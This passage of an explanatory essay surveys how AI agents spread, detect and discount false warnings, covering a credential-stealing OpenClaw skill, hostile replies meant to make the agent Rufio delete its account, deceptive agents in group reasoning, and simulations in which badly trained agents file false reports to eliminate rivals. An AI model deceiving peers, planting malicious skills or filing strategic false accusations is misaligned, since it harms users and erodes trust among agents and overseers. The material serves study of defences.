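It was still reasonable to reject the email, because false claims of this kind were probably far more common than true ones in a laboratory full of people trying to trick the agents. But it may not have been reasonable to ignore it completely. If a thief could do 100 times as much harm as a short pause, the belief threshold is 1%, below the 1.9% in the example. The agents should then have taken some precaution even though the email was probably false, such as refusing to delete anything on the Discord account's orders until Andy confirmed his identity another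 way.

A trickster could also exploit such a pause, because one email would partly lock Andy out of his own agents. The pause should cover only actions that are hard to undo, and a code word would let the real Andy end it at once. The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph, but both agents refused it. Doug argued that the sender controlled these methods of proof. Shapira and colleagues consider this argument sound, but point out that it leaves an owner who really has lost his accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust.

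### False warnings that outlast their caller

A written warning can keep circulating long after the first alarm, unlike an alarm cascade among reef fish. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents in which each agent held part of the evidence and the group had to combine it. One deceiver holding a key piece of evidence was enough to seriously impair the group's search for the facts, and honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence made groups less likely to agree on the false answer but did not lead them to agree on the true one.

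*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how this can become a loop. Honest agents accept a false claim, remember it and republish it, and other agents then treat it as evidence. Discrediting the original caller may not stop the loop, because by then agents with good records are making the claim themselves.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and that an agent is three times as likely to report the danger if it is real than if it is not. One report raises the chance to 2.9%, and five independent reports would raise it to 71%. If four of the five agents only repeated the first, the chance is still 2.9%, but a listener that cannot tell where the reports came from may act as if it were 71%. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that systems keep first-hand evidence separate from repetition and check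 whether sources are independent.

### Tracing a warning on Moltbook

An agent called eudaemon_0 posted a widely read warning on Moltbook about malicious "skills", which are add-ons that teach agents new tasks. The warning had a first-hand source. According to BornAgainBeardy (2026) in *Moltbook Weekly*, an AI agent's blog, another agent, Rufio, had scanned 286 skills and found one that posed as a weather tool while stealing users' credentials. BornAgainBeardy also reports that the post had 4,016 upvotes and over 106,000 comments, and calls the number of comments suspicious.

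Rufio is an agent that belongs to the security company Permiso. The company's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* describes how staff told Rufio to look for threats to agents and their users. Rufio found a weather skill that worked as advertised but also sent credentials to an outside server. The skill was for OpenClaw, the program that ran Ash and the other agents in the laboratory.

Other sources support the warning. Permiso attributes the weather skill to someone using the name "rankaj", and VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, lists a skill of that name as leaking data. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated an attack through the same skills marketplace.

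One malicious skill in 286 is a rate of 0.35%. At that rate, inspecting every skill before installing it is worthwhile if having credentials stolen is more than 286 times as bad as doing an inspection, assuming the inspection would catch the theft. The real rate was probably higher, since Permiso found three more malicious skills from a second group, which together had more than 377 downloads. We can't tell from upvotes whether agents that read the warning started inspecting skills.

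Agents that posted honest warnings also became targets. When Rufio posted warnings, it received replies containing hostile instructions, including one designed to make it delete its account. Permiso found another account that used invented statistics from an "Agent Trust Index" to seem authoritative. A flaw in Moltbook had also exposed the keys that control agents' accounts, so a warning from a trusted name might have come from an impostor.

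eudaemon_0 proposed borrowing the idea of *isnād* from Islamic scholarship, where a saying of the Prophet is only as trustworthy as the chain of people who passed it on. A similar record for warnings would show whether five reports came from one source. It would be less useful if attackers could post in the name of anyone in the chain.

### Cautionary replies on Moltbook

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for caution in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as containing instructions if it used words such as "run", "should" or "steps", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as cautionary if it used wording such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Replies to posts with instructions were more often cautionary than replies to other posts, though most comments were neutral.

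This method measures cautious wording, not whether the caution was right. It can also count agreement as criticism. If one agent posts that others should inspect their skills and another agrees that unchecked skills are unsafe, the method may count the reply as caution against the post. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether agents followed the instructions. Their data included so few comments that at least 85% of the posts had none.

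It is also uncertain whether agents wrote all of the posts and comments. Manik and Wang treat them as the work of AI agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that people with an access key could post through agents' accounts. It cites an analysis of the site's first three days that found authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more direct objections, though to spam rather than danger. Posts from a token-trading scheme made up 96% of all posts on Moltbook on 9 February 2026. Of 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities unrelated to it, 34% complained. Nearly two-thirds of all posts that month received no comments, so an ordinary warning could easily have gone unanswered.

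### False reports that remove a rival

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a setting where agents could benefit from giving false warnings, unlike in the cases described so far. Agents competed at marketing, running chatbots, or fishing, and could report rivals for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused from the game. Half the agents were ordinary rule-followers. In one set of runs, the researchers had trained the other half on harmful advice and insecure code, unrelated to the game or to reporting.

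In marketing and chatbots, these badly trained agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the others, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In fishing, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that removing any rival helps in the first two games, but in fishing, removing the agents that take too many fish helps most. This resembles the evidence that monkeys and drongos give more false alarms when they have more to gain.

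The researchers then tried giving less weight to unreliable reporters. One version used the earlier counting rule, starting each agent with two true reports and one false report. An agent could exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. After 10 true and 20 false reports, its score would still be 36%. In another version, each false report counted for more than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, the same agent's score falls to 2%. This rule was the best or second-best of the five systems they tested in 11 of 12 settings.

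Over a longer period, though, it would also silence honest agents that make occasional mistakes. With the same penalties, an agent that is right 90% of the time would score 36% after 100 reports and 6% after 1,000. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. Letting old mistakes expire would help these honest agents, but it would also help liars that wait long enough between lies.

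### Do agents discount a peer that gives false alarms?

In these simulations, the system rather than the other agents discounted false reporters. Although several studies come close, no published experiment seems to have given language models the magpies' test, in which one familiar caller repeatedly gives false alarms and another gives true ones.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, used Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves. They showed 1,224 accusations to 40 versions of open models and measured each change in suspicion on a scale from −3 to 3. If a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 when the accuser was a villager and 0.96 when it was a wolf. The similar response to wolves reflects an earlier mistake, since a model that trusts a wolf has already failed to recognize it as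 one.

More worryingly, models usually became less suspicious of the accuser, even though wolves also make accusations, so a false accuser could gain credibility by accusing someone. The largest models resisted accusations from wolves they already distrusted, and their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12. But they also gave little weight to accusations from villagers they wrongly distrusted, which raised their suspicion of the accused by only 0.10. Yang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

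Agents can also check what others tell them against their own experience. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents post public gossip about how others had behaved, and found that this check helped them filter out untruthful messages. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that agents could identify a hidden adversary within a few negotiations, but that without further guidance this did not significantly improve their results.

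*Trust Between AI Agents* measured how models treat a teammate after it gives wrong answers. In its escape game, an agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, or use the answer unchecked and risk dying if it was wrong. When the teammate was always right, four of the six models made 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions with no memory of earlier games. After one wrong answer in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% for the version without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 instead checked the whole team more, including those that had made no mistakes.

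The timing of mistakes also mattered. After a teammate gave wrong answers in two games in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the two mistakes were four games apart, it aimed 24%, about the same as after a single mistake. A plain count of mistakes would treat both cases alike, and a rule that gave recent mistakes more weight would penalize the spread-out ones more. There were only ten runs of each kind, and the mistakes were wrong answers, not false alarms. But if agents judge false alarms in the same way, a dishonest caller could keep their trust longer by spacing them out.
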